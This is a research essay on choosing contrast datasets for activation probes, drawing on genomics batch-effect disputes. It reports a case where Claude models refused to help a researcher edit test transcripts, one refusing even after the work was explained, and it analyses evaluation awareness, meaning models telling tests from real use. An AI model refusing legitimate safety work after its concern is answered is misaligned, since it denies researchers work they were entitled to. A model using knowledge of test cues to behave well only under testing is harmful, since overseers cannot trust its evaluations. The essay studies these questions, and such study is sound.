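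Variation in the property causes this problem for contrastive PCA, so a background in which every example has the property would be harmless. Weinberger, Covert and Lee (2023), in *Feature Selection in the Contrastive Analysis Setting*, require the background data to hold the factor of interest at one fixed value, which could be "no disease" or one particular disease status. For a difference in means, a background in which every example has the property would be the worst choice, because the property would cancel completely.

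Researchers can easily over-match by accident. In epidemiology, over-matching includes matching patients and controls on something the exposure itself causes, which removes part of the effect the study was meant to measure. Similarly, a researcher studying deception might take a phishing email and replace only its fake link with a real one. Both versions still impersonate a bank and invent an emergency, so most of the deception cancels out and the difference mainly represents the link.

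Choosing a background is harder when the property of interest usually occurs with another property. Weinberger and colleagues first train an autoencoder on the background data alone to get a compact summary of the uninteresting variation. They then freeze the autoencoder and select the target-data features that, combined with this summary, best help a second network reconstruct the target examples. Training both parts together would risk "leakage", in which the background summary absorbs some of the variation of interest.

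The proof that the procedure works assumes that the interesting and uninteresting factors are roughly independent. Suppose deceptive answers are usually evasive, and honest answers in the background also vary in how evasive they are. The background summary will then cover evasiveness, so the second step is less likely to pick features of deception that overlap with it. Whether this is a success or a failure depends on whether evasiveness counts as part of deception, which the researcher has to decide, ideally before seeing the results.

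### Options for text

Researchers who contrast activations usually choose among five kinds of background:

| Background | What it mostly removes | What it leaves besides the property | When it also removes the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic pool, such as web pages | What most text has in common | Topic, format, style, length | When the property is common in the pool |
| Topic-matched text | Subject matter | Format, style, length | When the topic is part of the property |
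| Minimal pairs | Everything outside the changed words | The changed words themselves | When the unchanged words still carry the property |
| Same prompt under two system prompts | The user's question | The instruction and its side effects on style | When the model ignores the instruction |
| Mean of many other classes | What the classes share on average | Anything peculiar to the target texts | When the other classes are close relatives |

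A generic pool takes little effort to assemble and can be reused for hundreds of concepts. Its results are useful for a first look but should be named narrowly. For example, "deceptive chat compared with web text" describes the vector better than "deception". Matching the background dataset to the target dataset on topic removes topic differences, a large and common nuisance factor that skewed the steering vectors of Xenos and colleagues.

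The two texts in a minimal pair differ by only a word or two. Each pair is very specific, as with "hot dog" and "cold dog", so researchers average over many pairs with different wording. Averaging dilutes whatever is peculiar to one pair, but it can't remove a difference that all the pairs share. If the false version of every statement contains the word "not", the resulting vector will represent negation along with falsehood.

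A researcher can use system prompts to create the contrast by asking the same questions twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to lie. The model can write its own answers, which then also differ in wording, or the researcher can supply identical answers so that only the instruction differs. Either way, being told to lie is hard to separate from lying, which may be why a probe trained on such instructions scored below chance in the tests by von Klinski and colleagues.

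Subtracting the mean of many classes raises the question of whether the target class should be part of that mean. For a difference in means it barely matters. With *K* classes of equal size,

target mean − overall mean = (1 − 1/*K*) × (target mean − mean of the other classes)

With ten classes, including the target in the background shortens the vector by 10% without changing its direction. The choice of the other classes matters far more. If the target is French text and the other nine classes are also foreign languages, the vector represents what distinguishes French from those languages. If the other nine are English texts on various topics, the vector also contains everything the model represents about text not being English. Adding a class changes the vectors for all the existing classes.

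A chatbot monitor has to pick deceptive answers out of ordinary traffic, so its background should include a representative sample of that traffic. Testing whether a model represents deception separately from role-play requires a background that contains honest role-play, and a few hundred well-chosen conversations would be more useful for this than a million web pages.

### Testing a candidate background

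Statisticians have developed two checks on the fit between a target set and a background set, both of which compare the directions in which the datasets vary. Park, Sun and colleagues introduced BasCoD in *Systematic Background Selection for Enhanced Contrastive Dimension Reduction* because researchers had no established criterion for selecting backgrounds. BasCoD tests whether a candidate background varies in some way that the target set doesn't.

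As Hawke and colleagues describe it, the linear version models each example in a dataset as

*x* = Γ₍c₎*c* + Γ₍s₎*s* + noise

where the factors *c* occur in the target and background sets alike, the factors *s* are specific to one dataset, and the columns of the two Γ matrices are the directions along which the factors shift the data. A valid background has no specific factors, so all its directions lie inside the subspace in which the target varies. The test has four steps:

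1. Estimate the full matrix of directions for the target, Γ₀, and for the candidate background, Γ₁.
2. Project each column of Γ₁ onto the subspace spanned by the columns of Γ₀. If P₀ is this projection, the null hypothesis is Γ₁ = P₀Γ₁, meaning that the projection changes nothing.
3. Compute the correlation between each column and its projection, and stabilise it with Fisher's transformation, ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)).
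4. Combine the evidence from all the columns into one χ² statistic with Fisher's method. A small p-value means that the background has variation of its own, and the researcher should reject it.

Autoencoders and other nonlinear methods have no Γ to compare, so BasCoD approximates it with the coefficients from regressing the data on the learned representation.

BasCoD can't detect a background that matches the target too closely. Even the target set itself would pass as a background, because it has no variation that the target lacks. A small sample also makes a bad background more likely to pass, because the test's null hypothesis is that the background is valid.

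Contrastive dimension estimation tests whether the target set varies in any direction that the background doesn't. Hawke and colleagues introduced it in *Contrastive dimension reduction: when and how?* (2024). They assume that each dataset is a linear combination of a few normally distributed factors, plus noise with the same variance in every direction. Apart from the noise, the target then varies within a subspace of dimension *d*₍x₎ and the background within one of dimension *d*₍y₎. The researcher has to estimate both dimensions beforehand.

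The method compares the subspaces by their principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest one available among directions perpendicular to those already used. To compute them, the researcher puts the leading *d*₍x₎ eigenvectors of the target covariance into a matrix U₍x₎ and the leading *d*₍y₎ eigenvectors of the background covariance into U₍y₎. The singular values of U₍x₎ᵀU₍y₎ are the cosines of the angles. The estimated number of directions that only the target has is then

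(number of cosines below 1 − ε) + max(*d*₍x₎ − *d*₍y₎, 0)

The tolerance ε allows for sampling error. Hawke and colleagues set it to 0.1, which ignores angles below about 26 degrees. The last term is there because a larger subspace can't fit inside a smaller one.

A bootstrap tests whether the largest angle could be due to chance. Each round draws a new target sample from the target set and a new background sample from the target and background sets pooled together. Pooling adds target examples to the background, which simulates the case where the target has no structure of its own. The p-value is the share of 1,000 rounds in which the smallest cosine is lower than in the real data. The test applies only when *d*₍x₎ is no larger than *d*₍y₎.

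An idealised case shows what each check can catch. Suppose the target answers vary along three perpendicular directions, for topic, length and deception, and there is unlimited data:

| What varies in the background | BasCoD | Directions that only the target has |
|---|---|---|
| Topic, length | Accepts | 1 (deception) |
| Length | Accepts | 2 (topic, deception) |
| Topic, length, deception | Accepts | 0 |
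| Topic, length, code formatting | Rejects | 1 (deception) |

BasCoD accepts both the background that fails to remove topic and the over-matched one that removes deception. Contrastive dimension estimation gives a count of 0 for the over-matched background, which reveals the problem. A count of 2 might alert a researcher who expected only one property, but the method doesn't label the directions. Neither check compares averages, so passing them is little evidence that a difference in means will isolate the intended property.

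Both checks also measure only whether the subspaces overlap, not how much the data vary within them. In the example where a tenth of the background had the property, the property's direction could be one of the leading background directions. The count would then be 0, even though contrastive PCA at α = 1 would still keep 64% of the property's variance.

In simulations with six target-only directions, Hawke and colleagues' estimator found all six in each of 100 runs. When there were none, it reported an average of 0.44. The estimator found at least one target-only direction in all ten of their real datasets, but the bootstrap test applied to only six of them, and only two gave p-values below 0.05. One of the other four compared photographs of celebrities with and without glasses, and its p-value was 0.14 even though the difference is obvious.

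Hawke and colleagues acknowledge that the test is conservative and suggest that nonlinear structure may also weaken it. Unequal sample sizes may have contributed too. There were 13,193 photographs with glasses and 189,406 without, so only about 6.5% of each resampled background would have had glasses, perhaps too few for it to resemble a background that contains them.

Nobody appears to have applied either check to a language model's activations. Park and colleagues used single-cell data, and the ten datasets in the 2024 paper contain images, gene and protein measurements, and wearable sensor readings. Applying the method to activations would raise at least two problems. The theoretical error bound grows with the ratio of dimensions to examples, so it would be of little use with 4,096 dimensions and 500 examples. The method also keeps only the leading eigenvectors of each dataset, but *Concepts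 Whisper* found that language models tend to represent concepts along low-variance directions. The target subspace could therefore exclude such a concept before the datasets are compared.

### The same dispute over lists of genes

Genomics researchers have argued for years about a background that consists of a list of genes. After an experiment has picked out, say, 500 genes whose activity changes with a disease, they often ask whether some pathway, a set of genes that work together, has more members among the 500 than chance would predict. This is over-representation analysis, or enrichment analysis. The number expected by chance is

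selected genes × (pathway genes in the background / all genes in the background)

Suppose 20 of the 500 selected genes belong to a pathway. If the background is the whole genome, with 20,000 genes of which 400 are in the pathway, the expected number by chance is 500 × 400/20,000 = 10. The enrichment is 2-fold, and the usual hypergeometric test gives a p-value of about 0.003. If the background is instead only the genes that the tissue expresses, say 10,000 genes of which 360 are in the pathway, the expected number rises to 500 × 360/10,000 = 18. The enrichment falls to 1.1-fold, and the p-value is about 0.35.

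Most of the 2-fold enrichment came from the choice of tissue. The pathway makes up 2% of the genome and 3.6% of the genes active in the tissue, so a random selection of active genes would, on average, look 1.8-fold enriched against the whole genome. Only the remaining factor of 1.1 could be related to the disease.

Timmons, Szkop and Gallagher (2015), in *Multiple sources of bias confound functional enrichment analysis of global -omics data*, describe three ways a background can go wrong. The tissue may use a specialised set of genes, as in the example. The measuring device may cover some kinds of gene better than others. It may also detect changes more reliably in some of the genes it covers than in others. They point to a study of muscle before and after bed rest that found changes in metabolism and protein pathways. Muscle uses those pathways heavily anyway, so they were likely to turn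 up for almost any list of muscle genes.

Timmons and colleagues recommend a background of genes that the experiment measured reliably and found to be active. *Knowledge-based analysis of proteomics data* more loosely recommends everything the assay measured. In practice, the background often depends on the software. The protocol in *Enhancing Interpretation of Functional Enrichment Analysis Results with Advanced Network Visualizations* calls for all measured genes, but it uses all genes if the user doesn't supply a list. By contrast, *paraORA* describes a tool that takes the background list as an explicit input and excludes any selected gene that isn't on it.

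The same problem would arise with SAE features. A researcher might take the 500 features that differ most between deceptive and honest answers and report that an unusual number of them concern fiction. The fair comparison is with all the features that were active on those answers. If the answers contain a lot of fiction, comparing the 500 with the whole dictionary would only show that.

Software can also make the background too small. Ziemann, Schroeter and Bora (2024), in *Two subtle problems with overrepresentation analysis*, found that some popular tools discard every gene that belongs to no known pathway. In the example above, suppose that half of the 10,000 active genes belong to some pathway, but 300 of the 500 selected ones do. After the tool drops the other genes, the number expected by chance is 300 × 360/5,000 = 21.6, so a slightly enriched pathway looks slightly depleted. When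 Ziemann and colleagues restored the missing genes in seven real datasets, the number of significant results rose by 31% to 94% in six of them and by more in the seventh. On simulated data with a known answer, the correction made less difference, raising the share of true pathways found by 2.9% and lowering the share of findings that were true by 1.3%.

Stokes, Cen and colleagues (2023) give the most direct demonstration of the problem in *Transcriptomics for Clinical and Experimental Biology Research*. They analysed one list of 729 genes that respond to exercise in human muscle against four backgrounds: an entire pathway database, the active genes detected by each of two sequencing studies of muscle, and the active genes detected by a modern microarray. More than 450 biological processes were significant with the whole database as background, compared with more than 300 with a sequencing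 background and 178 with the microarray background.

This ordering depends on which genes are in the background list, not on how many. The microarray list had 18,605 genes, while the sequencing lists had 12,190 and 9,389, yet the microarray list produced fewer significant results. Stokes and colleagues also compared the background lists themselves with a pathway database, without selecting any genes for their response to exercise. The two sequencing lists appeared enriched for 415 and 402 pathways, and the microarray list for 14.

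Stokes and colleagues conclude that the microarray background is the least biased. That ranking needs some caution because they argue throughout for microarrays over sequencing, but it has some independent support. Blood vessel growth is a well-established response to exercise, and several processes involved in it were significant only with the microarray background.

They also analysed a list of genes that change with age, which was rich in genes for mitochondria, the parts of the cell that supply its energy. When the background came from sequencing data, this enrichment disappeared. Stokes and colleagues suggest that sequencing of muscle picks up these very active genes disproportionately. If so, the background already contained too many of these genes, and the comparison hid a real result.

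## Designing the data so that the property can be told apart from its source

A background set that matches the target set on topic and style can still give misleading results if the two sets come from different sources. Suppose every deceptive answer comes from one collection of transcripts and every honest answer from another. The difference in means then combines the effect of deception with the effects of everything else that differs between the collections. No later analysis of the same data can separate these effects, so researchers have to prevent the problem when they design the dataset, or else collect new data.

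### Two effects and one measurement

A regression model makes the problem precise. Write one coordinate of the activation for example *i* as

yᵢ = μ + βxᵢ + γsᵢ + noise

where xᵢ is 1 for a deceptive answer and 0 for an honest one, and sᵢ is 1 for the first collection and 0 for the second. The effect of deception is β and the effect of the source is γ. If all the deceptive answers come from the first collection and all the honest ones from the second, xᵢ equals sᵢ for every example. The two columns of the regression are then identical, and the model reduces to

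yᵢ = μ + (β + γ)xᵢ + noise

The data determine the sum β + γ but not each effect separately. *Is it species or is it batch?* (Irizarry, 2015) illustrates this with a sum of 10. Effects of 7 and 3 fit the data exactly as well as effects of 3 and 7, or any other pair that adds up to 10.

Statistical software may return a split anyway. A program that drops redundant columns would assign all 10 to whichever variable it kept, while ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, would return 5 and 5. Both splits come from the software's conventions. Subtracting each source's average, the simplest correction, would leave no difference because it removes both β and γ.

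A few exceptions make the split possible to estimate, but not precisely. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of deceptive and honest answers, and each group comes mostly from its own source. If the effects add and the noise is the same everywhere, the imbalance inflates the variance of the estimate of β by 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the two columns:

| Share of each group from its main source | Correlation r | Variance of the estimate, relative to a balanced design | Balanced examples that would be as informative as 1,000 of these |
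|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 2.8 | 360 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 25 | 40 |
| 100% | 1 | No estimate | 0 |

When source and label match in 99% of the 1,000 examples, the estimate depends almost entirely on the ten where they don't. If those ten are unusual in some other way, the estimate will be wrong.

A probe can still classify such data well until the property and the source come apart, as they did in Jayabahu's game.

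### Ancestry or year of processing

Spielman and colleagues' comparison of gene expression in two ethnic groups is an early example of near-complete confounding. They tested 4,197 genes and found that about a quarter differed in expression between people of European and Asian ancestry. *On the design and analysis of gene expression studies in human populations* (Akey, Biswas and colleagues, 2007) reanalysed the data with a less conservative method and estimated that at least 78% differed. Akey and colleagues considered this implausible, partly because they had recently estimated the figure for European and African ancestry at about 17%.

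The dates in the raw data files suggested an explanation. The laboratory had processed nearly all the European samples in 2003 and 2004, and nearly all the Asian samples in 2005 and 2006. Akey and colleagues estimated that 94% of genes differed by year of processing. After controlling for year, they found no evidence that any gene differed by ancestry. These results can't show whether year or ancestry caused the differences, because controlling for year also removes almost any effect of ancestry.

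Among the European samples alone, the measurements of 79% of genes differed between processing years, which a difference between Europeans and Asians can't explain. Processing could therefore have changed the measurements of most genes, although this doesn't show how much of the difference between the two populations it caused.

In a reply printed alongside, Spielman and Cheung conceded the overlap. They had written that they randomised the processing by population group, but they had not done so for the samples they compared. They defended their conclusion with a study by other researchers and evidence that differences in the frequency of particular genetic variants explained much of the difference in some genes. Akey and colleagues had already warned that the genetic evidence was vulnerable too, because any variant whose frequency differs between batches will also correlate with the batch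 effect. The independent study is stronger support because it doesn't rely on the confounded comparison.

### Species or sequencing batch

A larger dispute began in 2014, when the Mouse ENCODE Consortium, a project to catalogue the functional parts of the mouse genome, compared gene expression in human and mouse tissues. The samples clustered mainly by species. A mouse heart, for example, appeared more similar to a mouse brain or liver than to a human heart (Madhusoodanan, *Batch Effect Behind Species-Specific Results?*). Most earlier studies had found the opposite, and the new result raised doubts about using mice as models of human organs.

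A 2005 study had also found clustering by species, but according to Irizarry, it used a different microarray for each species, so microarray and species were completely confounded. Once researchers accounted for the microarray, the same tissue in the two species had far more expressed genes in common than different tissues did.

The consortium had tried to avoid this kind of mistake. In the older sequencing data it used, different laboratories had measured the two species at different times. Lin and colleagues, who wrote one of the consortium's papers, therefore collected new data on 13 tissues from each species in one laboratory with one protocol.

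Gilad and Mizrahi-Man (2015), in *A reanalysis of mouse ENCODE comparative gene expression data*, found that the new data had their own batch problem. They reconstructed the design from the identifiers that sequencing machines attach to each fragment they read. These identifiers record the machine, run and lane. The 26 samples had gone through the machines in five batches, only one of which contained both species. The other four formed two pairs, each with a human batch and a mouse batch of nearly the same tissues.

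Gilad and Mizrahi-Man first reproduced the clustering by species. They then corrected for batch with ComBat, a standard method, and the samples clustered by tissue instead. After the correction, the first principal component to separate the species was the sixth, which accounted for 6% of the variance. The first five together accounted for 56%. They also varied several other steps, such as how they counted gene activity and measured distance between samples, but only the batch correction changed the result much. They acknowledged that they found clustering by tissue more intuitive and would have been more willing to accept an analysis that produced it.

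The corrected plots can't refute the consortium's conclusions, because removing the batch effect also removes most of any species effect. The journal published the referees' reports on *A reanalysis of mouse ENCODE comparative gene expression data*, along with Gilad's response. Irizarry, one of the referees, asked why the paper applied ComBat at all. Another, Michael Eisen, saw the corrected analyses as illustrations of the design flaw rather than real results. Gilad agreed that correction was futile with such a design. The paper calls the consortium's conclusions "unwarranted, not wrong".

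Irizarry suggested a check similar to the one Akey and colleagues had used. It would compare the two machines that processed only mouse samples with each other, and likewise the two lanes that held only human samples. Large differences would show that machine or lane could matter a lot, but small ones would be less informative, because the mouse machines could resemble each other and still differ from the one used for humans. Gilad replied that this was beyond the scope of the paper, and that the consortium was responsible for ruling out a technical explanation.

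Vence reports in *Week in Review* that Michael Snyder, a member of the consortium, was not convinced that the reanalysis affected the results. Lin and colleagues sequenced their material again with a layout that no longer confounded machine and lane with species. The species still separated in the new plot, according to the blog post *mouse human transcriptomics and batch effects*, although it also seemed possible to line up matching tissues. Irizarry updated his article to say that the new data confirmed the original result, so machine and lane did not explain the clustering by species.

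That reply is strong evidence about the sequencing machines, but resequencing repeats only the last step of the experiment. Lior Pachter noted in his referee's report that the human tissues came from males and the mouse tissues from females, apart from the testes and ovaries. Mick Watson, the fourth referee, pointed to signs that laboratories had extracted the two species' tissues differently, such as much more ribosomal RNA in the human samples. Both differences coincide with species, and resequencing the same material can't remove either.

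### What other laboratories' data added

Sudmant, Alexis and Burge (2015), in *Meta-analysis of RNA-seq expression data across species, tissues and studies*, processed four datasets in the same way and measured how often a sample was closer to the same tissue in another species than to a different tissue in its own species. The figure was 79% to 98% in two earlier studies by other groups, depending on the distance measure and other details. It was 26% to 50% in the consortium's original data and 41% to 67% in the resequenced data.

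The two runs used the same prepared material, except that the second lacked one tissue, so the increase is good evidence that the original sequencing had exaggerated the clustering by species. The original sequencing can't be the whole explanation, since the resequenced data still clustered by tissue less often than the data from the other studies.

Much of the remaining gap came from the choice of tissues. Lin and colleagues had included several that resemble one another, and measurements from an independent human dataset confirmed the similarity. When Sudmant and colleagues kept only the five tissues common to all the studies (brain, heart, liver, kidney and testis), more than 71% of samples in the resequenced data clustered by tissue. They also compared samples only across studies, so that a shared batch could not make two samples look alike. At least 90% then clustered by tissue, unless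 the comparison included the original sequencing run.

The choice of tissues also helps explain why the consortium still saw a separation by species after resequencing. If most of the tissues are similar, the largest principal component usually separates the species, even when many samples are closest to the same tissue in the other species. Both sides' plots could be accurate, because whether samples group by species or by tissue depends on which tissues are in the dataset and how the analyst measures similarity.

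Whether expression varies more by organ or by species also depends on the gene. Hardison (2016), in *A guide to translation of research results from model organisms to human*, describes an analysis by Breschi and colleagues of 6,283 genes in six organs from seven species. Expression varied mainly by organ for 1,245 genes and mainly by species for 268. Another 2,661 varied little either way, and the remaining 2,109 fitted none of these groups. Clustering by tissue is now the better-supported general conclusion because of better-designed comparisons, not because the original data were corrected.

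### Crossing and randomising

A crossed design avoids the problem by including every combination of property and nuisance factor. With two sources and two labels, it has four cells: deceptive and honest answers from each source. If the cells are equal in size, the correlation between source and label is zero, and a regression can estimate both effects as precisely as the sample allows.

Crossing works only for factors the researcher has thought of, and the number of cells doubles with each two-level factor, so a property and four nuisance factors need 32 cells. Randomisation also covers factors nobody listed, which is why Irizarry recommends it for genomics experiments.

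Randomisation is often easy with text. A researcher could take 1,000 questions from one source and toss a coin for each to decide whether to request an honest or a deceptive answer. Topic would then be related to the label only by chance. If half of the questions were about medicine, the share of medical questions in the two groups would typically differ by about 3 percentage points. However, random assignment doesn't balance anything that arises afterwards, so length is still a confound if the deceptive answers turn out longer.

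Interpretability researchers have an advantage over biologists here because they can use a language model to rewrite a chat message as an exam question in seconds, while biologists can't turn a mouse heart into a human one. But the rewriting can introduce its own confounds, as a recent study of evaluation awareness illustrates.

### Evaluation awareness or benchmark format

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use. Safety researchers care about it because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would appear safer than it is. They often look for it by training a probe to separate benchmark questions from messages people sent to chatbots. But benchmarks usually have a rigid layout, such as a question followed by four lettered options, so the probe could succeed by recognising the layout.

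Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested this with a dataset that crossed context (evaluation or deployment) with format (benchmark or casual). The evaluation prompts in benchmark format came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which test general knowledge, school science and arithmetic. The casual evaluation prompts were the opening lines of conversations in MuTual, a test of dialogue reasoning. The casual deployment prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users had shared. For deployment prompts in benchmark format, Devbunova had the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrite ShareGPT messages as benchmark questions.

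Devbunova trained linear probes on activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token of each prompt. The standard probe saw only benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages, with 1,076 examples of each. A second probe saw all four groups, with a fifth of the data held out for testing. At layer 24, the probes classified these shares of each group as evaluation:

| Prompts | Intended context | Source | Standard probe | Probe trained on crossed data |
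|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines of dialogues | Evaluation | MuTual | 0% | 100% |
| Chat messages | Deployment | ShareGPT | 0% | 0% |
| Chat messages rewritten as benchmark questions | Deployment | ShareGPT | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The results were similar at the other layers Devbunova reports, from layer 8 to layer 31.

Devbunova ruled out length as an explanation for the standard probe's errors by matching the benchmark questions and chat messages on length. The benchmark questions had a median of 248 characters and the chat messages a median of 113. Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 length bins and sampled the same number of chat messages for each bin. The other two groups were not matched this way, and the rewritten messages were slightly longer and the dialogue lines shorter.

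For the other check, Devbunova removed answers that had leaked into the rewritten questions. DeepSeek-V3 had sometimes filled in an "Answer:" field, which real benchmark prompts leave empty. The standard probe classified 55% to 70% of the rewritten questions as evaluation before the answers were removed and 94% to 95% afterwards, so the leak had been hiding part of the effect of format.

The evidence that the standard probe relies on layout is strong, because the most important comparison uses messages from a single source, ShareGPT. Rewriting these messages as benchmark questions raised the share that the probe classified as evaluation from 0% to 94.5%, while rewriting them in a formal, academic tone without the benchmark layout left it at about 0%. The probe's failure on the MuTual lines is weaker evidence, since the first line of a conversation, without its test question, contains little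 to suggest a test.

### Source still equals label

The dataset can't support Devbunova's conclusion that the second probe learned the underlying concept of evaluation, because every deployment prompt comes from ShareGPT and every evaluation prompt comes from somewhere else. Crossing context with format separated the effects of those two factors, but the column for context is still identical to the column for "comes from ShareGPT". By the same algebra as before, only the sum of the effects of context and source is identifiable. The held-out examples don't help, because source and label are linked in the same way there.

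The second probe could use several traces of the source. ShareGPT users and exam writers ask about different subjects, and rewriting a question doesn't change its subject. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote only deployment prompts, so among the prompts in benchmark format, any sign of its style also identifies a prompt as deployment. The labels also depend on the source. Devbunova describes the MuTual lines as a proxy for evaluation, and little besides their origin makes them evaluation prompts. A rewritten ShareGPT message with four lettered options is labeled as deployment, though a reader could reasonably think it was a test.

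Devbunova's results on other datasets give reason to suspect that the second probe is responding to the source of the prompts. Both probes classified all 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, which test whether models refuse harmful requests, as deployment. A probe that recognised evaluation in general should have caught at least some of them. The result isn't conclusive, because these prompts are mostly plain requests that a real user might also send. Still, it provides no evidence that the second probe can recognise an evaluation from an unfamiliar source.

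A feature found in a follow-up study, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), also fits this explanation. The study reused the crossed dataset to examine SAE features in Gemma-3-1B-Instruct. The feature had an average strength of 12.3 on the real benchmark questions, but only 1.7 on the ShareGPT messages rewritten in the same format. The words most closely associated with it were "Statements" and its equivalents in other languages. MMLU includes many questions about whether two numbered statements are true, so the feature probably reflects that benchmark's common phrasing. A probe could use a cue like this to separate real benchmark questions from rewritten ones without representing evaluation.

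Nayan and colleagues also asked open-weight models directly whether prompts came from evaluation or deployment. On ordinary transcripts, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.676 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 0.644. On Devbunova's crossed dataset, the scores fell to 0.508 and 0.491, and the best of 32 validated runs reached only 0.622. The drop supports Devbunova's claim that both models and probes rely on format. It is less clear that the models made mistakes, because the correct answer for two of the four groups depends on where the text came from, which a reader couldn't be expected to tell from the text itself.

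A further experiment trained probes on separate data and applied them to the crossed dataset, which better tests whether the signal transfers to new sources. Across ten Gemma models, the AUROC at the best layer ranged from 0.63 to 0.75, but picking the best of 25 or more layers on the test data inflates this result. The average over layers was only 0.46 to 0.60. Some signal may transfer, but these figures are weak evidence for it.

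Nayan and colleagues also argue that models represent evaluation robustly, because a probe kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on rewritten prompts even as the model's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%. Those rewrites added the same text to every prompt, such as a request for a particular output format or a statement that the assistant was undergoing testing, and left the original prompts in place, along with whatever distinguished the two classes. Adding the same text to both classes can test whether a probe still works when prompts contain extra text, but it can't break a link between label and source.

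### A design that would separate them

The crossed dataset could have separated source from context without any extra cells. It needed a different assignment of sources to the four it had:

| Format | Context | Source in Devbunova's dataset | Source in a balanced version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Evaluation | Benchmarks | Benchmarks |
| Casual | Evaluation | MuTual | ShareGPT |
| Benchmark | Deployment | ShareGPT | ShareGPT |
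| Casual | Deployment | ShareGPT | Benchmarks |

In the balanced version, each source appears once in each context and once in each format, so source, context and format are uncorrelated. In a casual deployment prompt, a student might ask a chatbot for help with a science question from ARC. In a casual evaluation prompt, someone comparing chatbots might send a request from ShareGPT and mention that they will score the reply.

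Four cells are enough only if the effects of source, format and context are additive. If format matters more in evaluations than in deployment, the extra effect will look like an effect of source. Separating the two requires all eight combinations. The same model should rewrite the prompts in every cell, including prompts that don't need rewriting, so that its style can't be used to predict the label.

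This design makes the cues for evaluation the most likely confound. If every evaluation prompt mentions a score, the probe may learn to detect such mentions. A researcher could vary the cues, such as a grading rubric in some prompts and a suspiciously artificial situation in others. The decisive test would use sources and cues absent from training. A probe that had learned something general about evaluation should still do well on this test, while one that had learned to recognise the training sources would have no reliable basis for its answers.

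### Separating the task from the environment

An AI agent might recognise a test from more than the wording of its prompt. Its task might be unusual, or the simulated users and tools around it might behave unrealistically. The UK AI Security Institute separated these two factors in a study of four models, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026).

The researchers started with logs of their own institute's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model summarised the task in each log, and the researchers reran those tasks in a simulated environment, where another model played the user and produced the tool outputs. This gave them ordinary tasks in both real and simulated settings. They also ran simulated scenarios that gave models an opportunity to sabotage AI safety research.

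When models were shown one real and one simulated transcript of ordinary tasks, their accuracy at picking the simulated one was close to chance. The best, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. Accuracy was much higher when the models compared sabotage scenarios with real use, and they often explained that the situations seemed unusually sensitive or high-stakes. For these models and this simulator, the task was therefore a much stronger clue than the environment. A dataset that compared only sabotage tests with ordinary use would have mixed the effects of task and environment.

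The comparison has a small confound because all the real logs came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each model judged simulated transcripts it had produced itself. Part of Opus 4.5's 62% could come from recognising its own writing. This makes the near-chance results more convincing, since the models did poorly even with an extra clue.

The design also has only three of its four cells, because it includes no sensitive research tasks from real use. It therefore can't show whether a model would mistake a real task of this kind for a test. Souly and colleagues suggest that it might, in which case the model's suspicion would be less of a problem because it would affect tests and real use alike.

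Researchers may be able to collect the missing data, because people at AI laboratories and safety institutes do ask models for help with sensitive research. Souly and colleagues describe a case from their own work in which a researcher asked Claude Code to help edit transcripts so that models would report being in deployment during a test. Sonnet 4.5 refused until the researcher explained why the work was important, and the preview version of Opus 4.5 refused even after the explanation. With enough real sessions of this kind, researchers could train a probe on ordinary tasks in the two environments and test whether it still separated real from simulated sessions when the task was sensitive.

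## Correcting an unbalanced contrast after the data are collected

Researchers often inherit a contrast set that they can't redesign, or notice an imbalance only after collecting the data. A correction can still help if the property and the nuisance factor don't always occur together, or if the researcher has other evidence of the nuisance factor's effect. Most of the correction methods come from genomics, where they have also produced some false results.

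### Known batches

The most direct correction is to include each example's source in the regression, which then estimates the effect of deception by comparing deceptive and honest answers from the same source.

Many genomics researchers instead remove the batch effects first and then analyse the cleaned data as if it came from a single batch. ComBat is a popular method for this. As Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction*, describe it, ComBat models each measurement of a gene as

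baseline + group effect + batch shift + batch scale × noise

and then removes the estimated shift and scale. A batch may have only a few samples, so ComBat stabilises the estimates for each gene by borrowing information from the other genes, an approach called empirical Bayes. Earlier methods needed batches of more than 25 samples, according to Boston University's *‘Combatting’ Batch Effects When Combining Batches of Gene Expression Microarray Data*.

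Researchers can run ComBat with or without the group labels, but both options cause problems when the data are unbalanced. Suppose one batch has 9 cases and 1 control, and another has 1 case and 9 controls. Without the labels, ComBat roughly subtracts each batch's average. The first batch's average contains 90% of the group effect and the second's contains 10%, so the subtraction would leave only 36% of the difference between cases and controls. GenePattern's *ComBat (v2)*, a guide to the software, warns that unbalanced batches risk this kind of loss. Including the labels preserves the full difference but makes it look more certain than it is.

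### False confidence in adjusted data

In *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig worked out how large this false confidence is. In the example, each batch gives one estimate of the group effect, with variance σ²(1/9 + 1/1) = 1.11σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Averaging the two estimates halves the variance, so the standard error is 0.75σ. A test that treats the adjusted data as 10 cases against 10 controls uses a variance of σ²(1/10 + 1/10), which gives a standard error of 0.45σ.

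The test statistic is then 1.67 times too large. If the noise level were known, about 24% of tests on a gene with no real effect would come out significant at a nominal 5% threshold. Collecting more data in the same proportions doesn't help, because both standard errors shrink by the same factor.

An extreme case shows where the confidence comes from. Suppose there is no group effect and no batch effect, and 18 of the 20 samples measure exactly 0. By chance, the lone control in the first batch measures −1 and the lone case in the second measures +1. Within each batch, cases now exceed controls by 1, so the regression estimates a group effect of 1 and treats the rest of the pattern as a batch effect. After the adjustment, all ten cases are at 0.5 and all ten controls are at −0.5, a perfect separation produced by noise in two samples.

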